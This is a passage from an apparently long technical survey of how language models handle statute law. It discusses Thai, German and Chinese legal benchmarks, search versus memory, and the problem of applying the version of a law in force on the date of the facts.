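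On LawBench, search seems to matter far more, but the effect is suspiciously large. Untrained Qwen3-8B gained 27 points from the search system while averaging only 0.35 rounds of search per question. At most about a third of the questions could have involved a search, so those questions would have to gain 78 points on average to explain the improvement. The separate model that writes the final answer may account for part of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is many times larger than Legal-R1, did better than Legal-R1 when answering from memory alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also served as the LLM judge, but it led on the benchmarks' own scores too.

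The evidence that search helps is most convincing on LawBench's recitation task, which asks for the text of numbered provisions. Search improved 364 of the 500 answers. Without it, the trained planner gave an old version of Article 14 of China's consumer protection law that lacked the clause on personal information. It also recited Article 32 of the law on sole proprietorships when asked for Article 36. With search, the system got both right. However, its collection holds only laws now in force, so search would supply the wrong wording for a purchase made before the consumer law was amended.

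## Thai court cases put to 33 models, from memory and with the law supplied

A court usually applies the law as it stood at the time of the dispute, so a test based on real cases needs old versions of the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is such a test, built from 1,670 Thai court cases decided between 1949 and 2026. Models answered in three settings: from memory, with the sections of law the court used in the prompt, and with a tool that searches the law in force on the date of the decision. Comparing a model's three scores helps show whether it fails at recalling the law, finding it or applying it.

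The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.78 out of 10 with the search tool and 7.40 from memory. The best open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39 with the tool but 3.79 from memory. Most of the models further trained on Thai or legal text did no better from memory than the comparison models.

### From a decision to a mark

One case concerns a woman with voluntary social insurance who died without a spouse, children or living parents and had named no beneficiary. Her sister claimed an old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. A labour court held that the money was part of the estate and could go to the sister as an heir. One question is whether the court was right. The answer is no, because the Supreme Court held in 2014 that section 77 quater of the Social Security Act lists who can receive the money, and siblings were not on the list. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model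 that relies on the current text would probably answer that the sister should have won.

Claude Opus 5 picked test cases in which the court applied at least three substantive provisions. Claude Fable 5 then turned each case into a statement of facts with questions and answers, and human reviewers compared the result with the ruling. The reference answers are passages copied from the ruling, so unlike the answers in synthetic pairs, they don't depend on a model's understanding of the law.

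The court had answered 1,820 of the 4,071 questions in its rulings. The others ask which provisions govern, what follows from them, how several provisions interact, or how the ruling departed from the lower court's. If the 511 questions about lower courts cover only departures, as the description suggests, the lower court was wrong in every one, and a model could guess that.

The marks follow the Thai Bar Council's rules for examination essays. A wrong conclusion earns at most 4 out of 10, however good the reasoning. With the right conclusion, unusable reasoning earns 0 or 1, so a bare "no" in the sister's case would earn almost nothing. Acceptable reasoning earns 5 or 6, and very good reasoning 9 or 10.

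Three judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mark each answer, and the median is its score. The seven highest-scoring models come from the same three companies, and LLM judges tend to favour related models. But favouritism is unlikely to explain much of the ranking, because Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.62 with search, below six open models.

A separate citation score compares the sections in the answer with those the court relied on. If P is the share of cited sections that the court relied on, and R is the share of the court's sections that the answer cites, the score is

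F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The court relied on three sections for the question about the sister. An answer that cites two of them and nothing else has P = 1 and R = 0.67, and scores 0.80. An answer that cites all three along with three others has P = 0.5 and R = 1, and scores 0.67. The score ignores which version of a section an answer uses, so an answer can get full credit for citing section 77 quater while applying wording from after the decision.

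### What search added

Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran 33 models on 500 of the cases, which they keep secret so that developers cannot train on them. In the search setting, the model decides whether to search, how often and with what words. Each search returns the ten closest sections, and a program makes sure they come from the right date. These are the results for ten of the models.

| Model | From memory | With search | Court's sections supplied | Searches per case |
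|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 | 19.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open) | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 | 17.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (open) | 3.35 | 4.93 | 5.83 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B (open) | 2.05 | 3.23 | 4.29 | 6.5 |
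| Pathumma 8B Think (open) | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0.0 |

The search tool raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models by 0.21 to 2.60 points. The other six lost 0.08 to 0.31 points. Four of the six never used the tool, and Typhoon-S, a Thai model, used it in about a third of the cases. The sixth, Pathumma, was the only model that searched regularly without improving. The four that never searched saw no search results, so their small losses probably come from the change in the prompt.

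The open models that searched most also gained the most. The large proprietary models usually gained less because they already had much of the law in memory. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open model did with search. Its score from memory was 92% of its score with the court's sections supplied, the highest ratio of any model. Distillation aims for roughly this result, but the model presumably achieved it through general training on an enormous amount of text, so it doesn't show what a few thousand question-answer pairs can do for a small model.

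Large models may also have been trained on some of the rulings they have to predict, because the decisions are public even though the test questions are secret. *GPBam*, the German exam benchmark, is less open to this objection because its 81 cases are private. A check for long passages shared between a model's essay and the reference solution found no sign of memorised solutions. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100 on this benchmark without retrieval, so a model can do well from memory without having seen the solution.

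Some developers may choose based on cost. With search, Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $1.16 per case, GPT-6.1 Sol $0.13 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.02.

### Not knowing, not finding or not applying the law

The three scores divide the ten available points into parts. If *m* is a model's score from memory, *s* its score with search and *t* its score with the court's sections supplied, then

10 = m + (s − m) + (t − s) + (10 − t).

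The search tool adds s − m, a perfect search would add another t − s, and the model still loses 10 − t with the right text in its prompt. The values for three of the models are as follows.

| Model | Known from memory | Added by search | Lost by not finding the law | Lost with the right text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 2.60 | −0.01 | 3.62 |
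| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | −0.21 | 1.61 | 7.43 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recalled much less Thai law than Claude Fable 5.1, but its own searches helped it as much as the court's sections would have. Its remaining weakness is in applying the law. Qwen3-8B would do better if someone else did its searches, but it would still fail most questions.

All 33 models lost more points when working from the correct legal text than they lost by not finding it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ran 13 open models on all 1,670 cases, three times each. With the court's sections supplied, the best of them, Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 5.75, and the 13 models together reached the court's conclusion on about 60% of questions. The strongest open models were not in that run, but they scored at most 6.38 on the 500 secret cases.

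Poor reasoning probably doesn't account for all of these lost points. A court can also rely on earlier decisions and ministerial notices, which the supplied sections don't include, so even a good lawyer might not score 10.

The best models lost little by having to search, even though searches of the law in force found the court's sections only 48% of the time in the full run. The reason is less clear, but strong models can search again with different words and fill gaps from memory. They also cite many sections. With search, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 88% of the sections that the courts relied on, but only 39% of its citations were to those sections, which held its citation score to 0.515.

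Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude from such scores that even the best models find the right sections for only some of the questions. But recall was 88%, so the low score seems to reflect extra citations much more than missing ones. When answers included all the court's sections and at least as many others, 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's, and these answers still scored above the model's average. As with the GDPR answers, many of the extra citations may be relevant, but a reader would have to check about five of Claude Fable 5.1's citations to find two that the court used.

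Within a single model, the citation score also explained only about 13% of the differences in marks between answers.

### Thai and legal specialists

Nine of the 33 models are specialised versions of general models, mostly made by Thai or Southeast Asian groups. The table shows how each one's score differs from that of a general model with the same origins.

| Specialised model | Compared with | From memory | Sections supplied | With search | Searches per case |
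|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.83 | 2.9 → 4.7 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.35 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 17.6 → 16.6 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | −0.05 | −0.86 | −0.58 | 2.9 → 0.0 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.17 | +0.59 | +0.63 | 10.3 → 16.1 |
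| Typhoon-S 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.57 | +0.20 | +0.58 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| Pathumma 8B Think | Qwen3-8B | +0.54 | +0.13 | +0.50 | 0.0 → 2.8 |
| THaLLE 0.2 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.14 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | Qwen3-8B | −0.22 | −0.67 | −0.09 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The first five rows compare each model with the one its developers started from. The four 8B models descend from the same raw model as Qwen3-8B, but not from Qwen3-8B itself, so their rows compare two ways of training that raw model and don't isolate the effect of the final round of Thai training.

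Only three of the nine models scored higher when answering from memory, each by about half a point. Even these gains may not come from knowing the statutes. SEA-LION 30B gained 0.51, but its citation score from memory was only 0.04, so it may just have become better at reading and writing Thai.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train the law into a small model, but it doesn't directly test synthetic question-answer pairs. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the specialists as models trained further on Thai or legal text, and don't compare kinds of training data. The questions also cover 298 laws, and a model trained on many pairs from one act might do better on that act.

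In the full run, OpenThai 2.0 Legal's citation score was 0.474 with the court's sections supplied and 0.005 with the search tool. It never used the tool, although the model it came from averaged 2.9 searches per case. It answered from memory instead, but scored lower than in the memory setting, where it got 0.073. The scoring method may explain the difference. In the search setting, models are supposed to copy an identifier from the retrieved text, and OpenThai had retrieved nothing to copy from.

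*OpenThai 2.0 Legal* (Viriyayudhakorn, 2026) introduced its model as one that "knows the law by heart". Answering from memory, the model scored 1.18, compared with 1.23 for the model it was built from.

According to iApp Technology's documentation, *OpenThai 2.0 Legal*, the developers' hosted version searches 39 Thai laws on every request, rather than leaving the decision to search to the model, and returns the sections with the answer. The 0.005 is therefore a poor guide to how well that product cites the law. The setting with the sections supplied is closer to the hosted version, but the model scored only 1.92 there, against 2.78 for its base. The hosted version also searches current law, which would be the wrong text for the sister's case.

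OpenThai 2.0 Legal's answers were unusually erratic. Its citation score with the sections supplied rises from 0.474 to 0.705 if only the best of three attempts at each case counts. The score of Nemotron 3 Nano, a close relative of OpenThai's base model, rises only from 0.762 to 0.842. An answer in the wrong format gets no credit for citations, so some of the loss may come from formatting. All the models received the same prompts, and OpenThai 2.0 Legal might do better with prompts like those in its training.

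GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a legal version of a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows that specialised training need not have this effect. It did slightly worse than its base from memory, but it searched more and gained about 0.6 points both with search and with the sections supplied. Pellegrini's suspicion that fine-tuning makes a model neglect supplied text fits OpenThai 2.0 Legal well but doesn't fit GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal at all, so the details of the training must matter a good deal.

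### Fewer invented laws, but not more right ones

When answering from memory, the best models almost never fabricated a citation. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, and all of them exist. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni fabricated 53.0% of its citations. Across all the models, 82% of the fabricated citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

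Specialised training seems to reduce fabrication. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal fabricated 11.1% of its citations from memory, against 14.9% for its base. SEA-LION 30B fabricated 24.4%, against 44.3% for Nemotron 3 Nano. OpenThai 2.0 Legal fabricated 19.4% in the search setting, but it never searched, so this is effectively a rate from memory. That is far below its base's 53.0%, though the prompts in the two settings differ.

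But the trained models hardly improved at naming the right section. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal's citation score from memory was 0.12, about the same as its base model's. The fine-tuned Ontario model showed the same pattern.

The large proprietary models have a milder version of this problem. Several fabricated almost nothing from memory, but none had a citation score above 0.60. The score doesn't show which of their other citations are useful additions and which are misgrounded.

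### The right section in the wrong version

Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that half cite at least one provision that has since changed. The share is 67% for the Supreme Court.

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave the 13 open models two versions of the sections the court relied on: as they stood on the date of the decision and as they stood on 1 September 2026. Any section repealed by then was missing from the current version. A case counts as amended or repealed if any section the court relied on has since been amended or repealed.

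| Cases | Number | Points lost with current law | Right conclusion, old law | Right conclusion, current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 58.4% | 53.9% |

The models usually reached the same conclusion with either version of the law, so most of the drop in marks came from weaker reasoning. Among answers with the right conclusion, the average mark fell from 4.83 to 3.88 on repealed law.

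The average loss on amended law was 0.45 points in the 428 cases where an amendment changed the rule behind the question, and zero in the 331 where it changed only the wording. A change of wording can look more important than it is. When Thailand rewrote section 1533 of its Civil and Commercial Code, on dividing property after a divorce, it replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but kept the equal division.

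A change of rule can be much harder to notice. Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act used to protect good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections", but since 1999 it has mentioned only section 115. A court had revoked a sale under section 114, and buyers in that position lost their protection when the cross-reference changed. A model with the current text would probably reason correctly from it and give an outdated answer.

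The citation score fell by only 0.04 in the cases with a changed rule, because the section has the same number in both versions. A reader who looked up section 77 quater today would even find text that supports the wrong answer about the sister.

Across all the cases, the 13 models' average citation score fell from about 0.74 with the old text to 0.63 with the current text. The amended cases contribute far too little to explain the drop, so nearly all of it must come from the repealed provisions, which the models were no longer given. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that citation scores barely move in general, but this can't be true for repealed law. A citation check is therefore more likely to reveal a repealed law than an amended one.

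An average loss of 0.25 points can hide serious errors. One changed section is enough to put a case in the amended group, even if most of its questions depend on other sections. Weak models also score too low to lose many points. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 0.45 on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law.

When the models had to search instead, an index of the law in force on the decision date raised their scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, compared with an index of current law. The better index did not improve the scores of models that never searched.

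The decision date is only an approximation, because the facts may be years older. The researchers say that courts rarely cited laws that had already been repealed when they ruled. But if a law was amended during a case, the version the test treats as correct could be too new.

The experiment also does not show how often models recall outdated law from memory, even in the narcotics cases, where the court applied law that Thailand has since repealed in 69 of 74. The 13 open models had their lowest average from memory in that field, but also their second-lowest with the correct old text supplied, so the cases may just be difficult.

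### German public-law essays

*GPBam* tests whether supplying the law helps with a much longer task. Its cases come from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the state examination, and each requires a full legal opinion. The reference solutions average about 7,080 words and cite 52 different provisions. Three open models grade each opinion from 0 to 100, and the median grade is the score. The reference solution scores 100, and a solution to a different case scores 0.

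No lawyer has graded the essays. As a check, Claude Opus 5 graded 21 of them and ranked them much as the panel did, but the panel appeared more lenient towards fabricated provisions and reversed results. Those are serious faults in a legal opinion, so the better scores may be somewhat too high.

Seven open models wrote their essays without retrieval, with each of eight retrieval methods, and with the provisions cited in the reference solution. With ten results per case, standard search found 3.5% of the cited provisions, while a perfect search could have found only about 19%. The main difficulty seems to be vocabulary, because the facts of a case suggest legal doctrines that statutes rarely name. A sample of doctrinal terms appeared in 0.39% of statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions.

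Asking a model to name the likely provisions and then looking up their text found 9.0%, more than twice as many as standard search. This combines memory with retrieval in a useful way, because the model supplies only the section number from memory and the database supplies the wording. The method did worse than standard search on Bavarian state law, perhaps because models have memorized less of it.

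The most successful method also looked up provisions listed in the published summaries of court decisions. With 50 results, it found 23.9%. Yet the largest gain any retrieval method gave any model was 4.1 points out of 100, and three of the seven models showed no statistically significant gain from any method.

Two models took both the Thai and the German tests, which makes the contrast easier to see. All scores here are out of 100.

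| Model | Thai, from memory | Thai, sections supplied | German, from memory | German, provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.2 | 61.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 32.9 | 38.3 |

Supplying the law in the prompt raised scores by 15 to 23 points on the Thai questions but only 4 to 5 on the German essays. The scales are not equivalent, but the difference is large enough to matter. A Thai question depends on two or three sections, so having them settles much of the answer. A German essay needs dozens of provisions in the right order, with an argument for each. Even with 91% of the cited provisions in the prompt, no model cited more than 41.4% of them. These models may also know German law better than Thai law, in which case the supplied text would help less.

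A further experiment tested whether the models benefited from the text of the provisions or just from learning which ones mattered. Three models received the names of the correct provisions without the wording, and their scores changed by between −0.2 and 0.6 points, so the names alone helped little. This makes the Thai results with the court's sections supplied more credible, because those prompts also show which sections matter.

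Knowledge of the statutes does seem to matter. After the researchers controlled for a general index of model ability, the correlation between reciting provisions and writing good essays was still 0.75.

Reciting the law is not enough to write a good essay, however. Mistral Large scored 56.5 out of 100 for reciting the provisions most relevant to the exams and GPT-5-mini scored 21.7, but their essay scores were close, at 37.8 and 34.8. Putting the correct provisions in the prompt did not narrow the gap between stronger and weaker models either. The standard deviation of the seven models' scores was 7.2 without retrieval and 7.7 with those provisions.

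## German statutes that changed: keeping each kind of assistant up to date

A tenant in Germany who would suffer hardship by moving out can object to a landlord's notice. Until the end of 2024, § 574b of the Civil Code (BGB) required the objection in written form, meaning a letter with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, as Haufe explains, text form has been enough, so an email will do. An assistant that missed the change would wrongly tell a tenant that an objection emailed in 2025 was invalid, but an assistant also needs the old rule to assess an email from 2023 correctly.

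Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested for both errors with 312 questions about amended German provisions. The first, which they call post-cutoff staleness, occurs when a model applies superseded law because the change came after its training data ended. The second, recency bias, is a preference for newer law when an older version governs the facts. The Thai experiment gave models the wrong version to see what harm it did, whereas here the models had to find the right version themselves.

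### Questions that turn on a date

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 candidate questions from dated versions of six German statutes. For each question, it compared two successive versions of a section and invented a case whose outcome was meant to depend on which version applied. Two senior law students and a lawyer kept 312 of the questions. They rejected the rest mainly because the amendment was only editorial, the outcome was the same under both versions, the question was really several questions, or the answer contained legal errors.

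Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on changes after 1 November 2024. In one, a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, the tenant objects by email ten days later, and the landlord insists on a signed letter. Another 113 each depend on one older provision. For example, a police officer orders a blood test for a driver in March 2017 although a judge is available. That was unlawful then, but since August 2017 police have been able to order such tests themselves for certain traffic offences. The remaining 84 combine several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

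The models answered from memory, with web search, and with two forms of RAG. In both forms of RAG, a program extracts the date from the question by pattern matching and excludes every version of a statute that was not in force on that date. The model names the statute to search. One form then runs a dense search for the six closest chunks and gives the model the full sections they came from. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose sections.

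Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and its grades correlated at 0.85 with those of a legal expert on a sample of 192. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers with a perfect mark for the outcome, then for applying the right version of the statute.

| Questions and model | Memory | Web search | RAG, dense search | RAG, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
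| Recent change, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 | 83 / 71 |
| One old provision, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| One old provision, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
| One old provision, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| Several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
| Several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
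| Several provisions, DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

Both forms of RAG scored higher than memory in every row. The outcome scores also make memory look better than it is. From memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions about recent changes, but its reasoning didn't get a perfect mark on any of them. Many of the questions have a yes or no answer, so some of the right outcomes were probably luck.

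The memory setting was also unfair because its prompt told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, though there were none, and to give a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. A model that followed this prompt strictly would have refused every question. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions on one old provision. Excluding those refusals raises Claude's score for outcomes from 35% to about 45%, still far below its scores with RAG.

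Refusals also explain most of ChatGPT-5.2's apparent weakness on several provisions. With dense search, it refused to answer 20 of the 84 questions and got 75% of the rest right, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, which refused none. If the search had missed a provision, refusing was the better response.

Getting the date right solved much of the problem, but not all of it. DeepSeek got a perfect mark for applying the right version on fewer than half of the questions about old law, even though the date filter should leave little opportunity to apply the wrong one. The model may have searched the wrong statute, missed the section or answered from memory. Even the stronger models gave perfect reasoning on only about half of the single-provision questions with RAG.

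### Why web search was unreliable

Web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 24% to 63%, did little for ChatGPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, and slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score compared with memory alone. Part of the variation may come from how the systems searched. The OpenAI and Anthropic models determined whether to search and what to search for, while a script fetched snippets for DeepSeek.

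Old law is also harder to find on the web. Prior and colleagues split the questions about older provisions at 30 October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the more recent group. In the other settings, the average difference was about 0.05 and not statistically significant. The researchers describe the evidence for recency bias as mixed, and it points more to the pages that web search returns than to the models themselves.

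This is partly because the official German website offers nearly all federal legislation, but only in the latest version, according to *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021). Anyone who looks up the police officer's powers there will find the rule that took effect five months too late to apply.

Printing dates next to search results may not be enough. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models that re-rank search results ranked passages higher when they had more recent dates, although the text was otherwise unchanged. Using dates to exclude versions of a statute before the model sees them seems safer.

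### A new entry for § 574b

The change to § 574b came in the Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to reduce bureaucracy that amends about 70 laws. Much of it consists of instructions to swap words, such as replacing "in writing" with "in text form" in § 437 of the Commercial Code. Deutscher Mietgerichtstag's *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete* (2024) dates the act to 23 October 2024, so developers had about ten weeks to prepare.

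In a RAG system, the developer can update the entry for § 574b without changing the model's weights. The developer gives the old entry an end date of 31 December 2024 and adds a second entry with the new wording, its own embedding and a start date of 1 January 2025. The second entry can be added in November 2024, because the filter excludes it from questions about earlier dates. The filter leaves only the new entry for the email of 20 February 2025. It leaves only the old one for an email from 2023, and the tenant correctly learns that the objection needed a signature.

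Similarity search cannot replace the filter, because it barely distinguishes the two versions. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) tested a filter on the French tax code, whose main part has 3,696 articles in 21,040 versions. Their system searches for the article, then a program selects the version in force on the date in the question. Eleven models averaged 98.3% on 209 questions this way, compared with 2.7% when they received the current text of the right article.

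The 2.7% is not very informative, because the team kept a question only if no model had answered it from memory and, with one exception, its answer is missing from the current text. The 98.3% is more informative, though the conditions were favourable. About 84% of the questions named the article, whereas a tenant who asks about an email will not mention § 574b. Each question also asked for a specific figure, such as a threshold or allowance.

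A program can also choose the wrong date. The tenant's question contains two dates, and the reference answer uses the date of the objection. If the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected in January 2025, a program that took the first date would supply the old rule. Pattern matching also doesn't help much with phrases like "last winter".

Sometimes the date of the facts doesn't determine which version of a statute applies. The same act relaxed the written-form rule for long commercial leases. Thaler, Aufderhaar and Werthmüller (2025) explain in *Schriftform oder Textform bei langfristigen Mietverträgen* that the change first applied only to leases that the parties signed or amended from 2025 on, and to older leases from 2026. For a dispute in June 2025 about an unamended lease from 2020, a plain date filter would return the new text, which did not yet apply.

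The act also shortened the period for which businesses must keep invoices under § 14b of the VAT Act from ten years to eight. The shorter period also covers old invoices whose ten years had not already run out, but for banks and insurers it took effect a year later. These conditions are in § 27(40), far from the rule they limit. A developer could attach such transitional provisions to the sections they affect, but somebody has to read the amending act to find them.

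### Where the current text comes from

All this assumes that the developer has the new wording. German amending acts are published as instructions, and somebody has to apply them to the old text to produce a consolidated version. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) found that the official website had still not incorporated one act into a data protection statute more than 14 months after the act took effect. A RAG system that copied the site every night would have been out of date throughout.

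Courts can make the same mistake. In October 2019, an appeals court in Baden-Württemberg banned evening matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium on the basis of noise limits that a more lenient regulation had replaced two years earlier.

Germany also has no official archive of old consolidated versions. The private site buzer.de, which supplied the texts for the 312 questions, has unofficial consolidations from 2006 onward. The commercial provider juris has versions from 1990 onward, according to *Measuring Law Over Time*, but the juris licence did not let those researchers share the text.

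A language model could do the consolidation. Prior, Hof and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini apply 908 amendments to sections of four German codes. Its text matched the published version exactly in 50.3% of cases. When it had to apply several amendments in a row, 2.8 on average, only 20.5% of the results matched. After one wrong step, the text may lack the words that the next amendment is meant to change.

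As with ROUGE in LegalOne's training, a single wrong word barely changes standard similarity scores, and the results averaged about 0.98 on a measure of similar meaning. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact results and judged that 48 made a material or more serious change to the law. If that share holds for all the inexact results, about a quarter of the 908 consolidations were materially wrong. Most were easy to correct once the expert had found the error.

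GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. Some of the errors came from extracting text from multi-column PDFs. The paper describes an older rule-based system for Japanese statutes that reached 99.47% accuracy with 16 text patterns and structured files, so better source files might help more than a better model. The team left out five gazette issues with retroactive amendments because the official website's daily snapshots do not show backdated changes.

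Their prototype takes 10 to 30 minutes to reconstruct the versions of one law since 2019. At that rate, processing the 70 or so laws in the 2024 act one after another would take 12 to 35 hours. Applying only the latest amendment should be faster. A lawyer also has to spend time checking the results, but the paper gives no figure for this.

Storing versions also doesn't help if the index dates only whole documents. De Martim points out that such an index holds many nearly identical copies of a statute, and a search without a date filter may return several at once. By de Martim's test, a good system returns the text in force on the date in question or states that there was none.

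### Whether a second model notices

Developers might hope an LLM judge will catch answers based on superseded law. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this on internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact record of which document replaced which. The judges checked answers that cited a replaced document, and they saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In most runs, they also saw a line from the record about the cited document.

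With the correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
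|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

An incomplete record was worse than none, because the judges trusted it over the documents they were given. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. Warning the judges that the record had gaps restored most of the catches for three of them, but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 again objected to 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

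The tests covered technical standards, and statutes are probably harder. A new standard has a new number, but § 574b kept its number when it was amended. A judge checking an old answer against only the old wording will find that the wording supports it. If the amendment never reached the index, a judge with access to the same index is unlikely to notice the change.

### Retraining on the new rule

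A closed-book model has no entry for § 574b that a developer could replace. To update the model, the developer first needs the same consolidated text as for RAG, so that a language model can write new question-answer pairs from it, and must then complete several more steps.

The first step is to find the pairs based on the old law. The graded pipeline for the German codes allows up to 13 pairs per section, plus scenarios that combine sections. Pairs labeled § 574b are easy to find, but a search for that number could miss a scenario about another section that also mentions that the tenant must object in writing.

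If outdated pairs are overlooked and stay in the training set, the model will keep giving the old answer some of the time. Suppose the training set has 12 new pairs and three old ones, all asking the same question without a date. The loss is lowest when the model gives the old answer with a probability of 3/15, or 20%.

Next, a model writes replacement pairs and someone reviews them. Prior and colleagues accepted 45% of their date-dependent questions. At that rate, 13 usable pairs would take about 29 candidates, though ordinary pairs should be easier to get right. Training on the German pairs took 9 to 10 hours, and a full rerun would take about as long for one changed section as for a hundred, which is a reason to collect amendments and retrain occasionally. However, the model is out of date between runs.

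Training new LoRA matrices on the original model removes what the old pairs taught, but not what the original model learned from the web, where older guides for tenants presumably still say that an objection needs a signature. RAG is less exposed to this problem but not immune. *BLT* (2023) put an altered section of the US Code in the prompt and asked for its text. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in 17 of 1,000 cases.

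The developer must also decide how to handle the email from 2023. If the new pairs replace the old ones, the model is no longer trained on the rule that governs that email. If the training set keeps both, each pair needs a date, and the model has to learn that the answer changes on 1 January 2025. It would also have to learn when and how every other amendment changes the answer.

### What models remember about dates

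Models are not very good at remembering which version of a law applied when. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on when versions of Chinese statutes took effect, which version was in force on a given date, and whether a given version was in force on that date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and then with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Effective date | Version in force | In force, yes or no |
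|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 / 85.8 | 59.5 / 60.6 | 64.2 / 92.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 / 80.6 | 60.0 / 58.6 | 66.9 / 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0 / 59.0 | 40.0 / 37.4 | 49.2 / 78.9 |
| LegalOne-8B | 43.7 / 74.2 | 24.6 / 47.1 | 54.8 / 86.9 |

Reasoning helped greatly with the yes-or-no questions, probably because it lets a model compare the dates it recalls. It helped much less with naming the version, where even the best score was about 61%. LegalOne-8B, which its developers trained to recite Chinese statutes, was less accurate about the versions than Qwen3.5-9B when neither model used reasoning, but more accurate when both did.

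About 85% of the wrong answers named the right statute with the wrong version label. Without reasoning, most of GPT-5.4's errors of this kind left out a label such as "2009 Amendment", and the test treats an answer with no label as referring to the original version. LegalOne-8B more often added a label to a law that had none. With reasoning, it added far fewer but left out far more. Because these questions test version labels rather than the wording of the law, a model that gets a label wrong might still be able to state the old rule correctly. But to answer questions about past facts from memory, it also has to connect the rule to a date in some way.

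### Separate adapters for separate periods

Another approach keeps old and new law in different weights. In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) freeze a model and train adapters, small added modules that serve the same purpose as LoRA matrices. They train one adapter at a time on court judgments in date order. When the next judgments become unusually hard to predict, the system freezes the current adapter and continues training on a copy of it.

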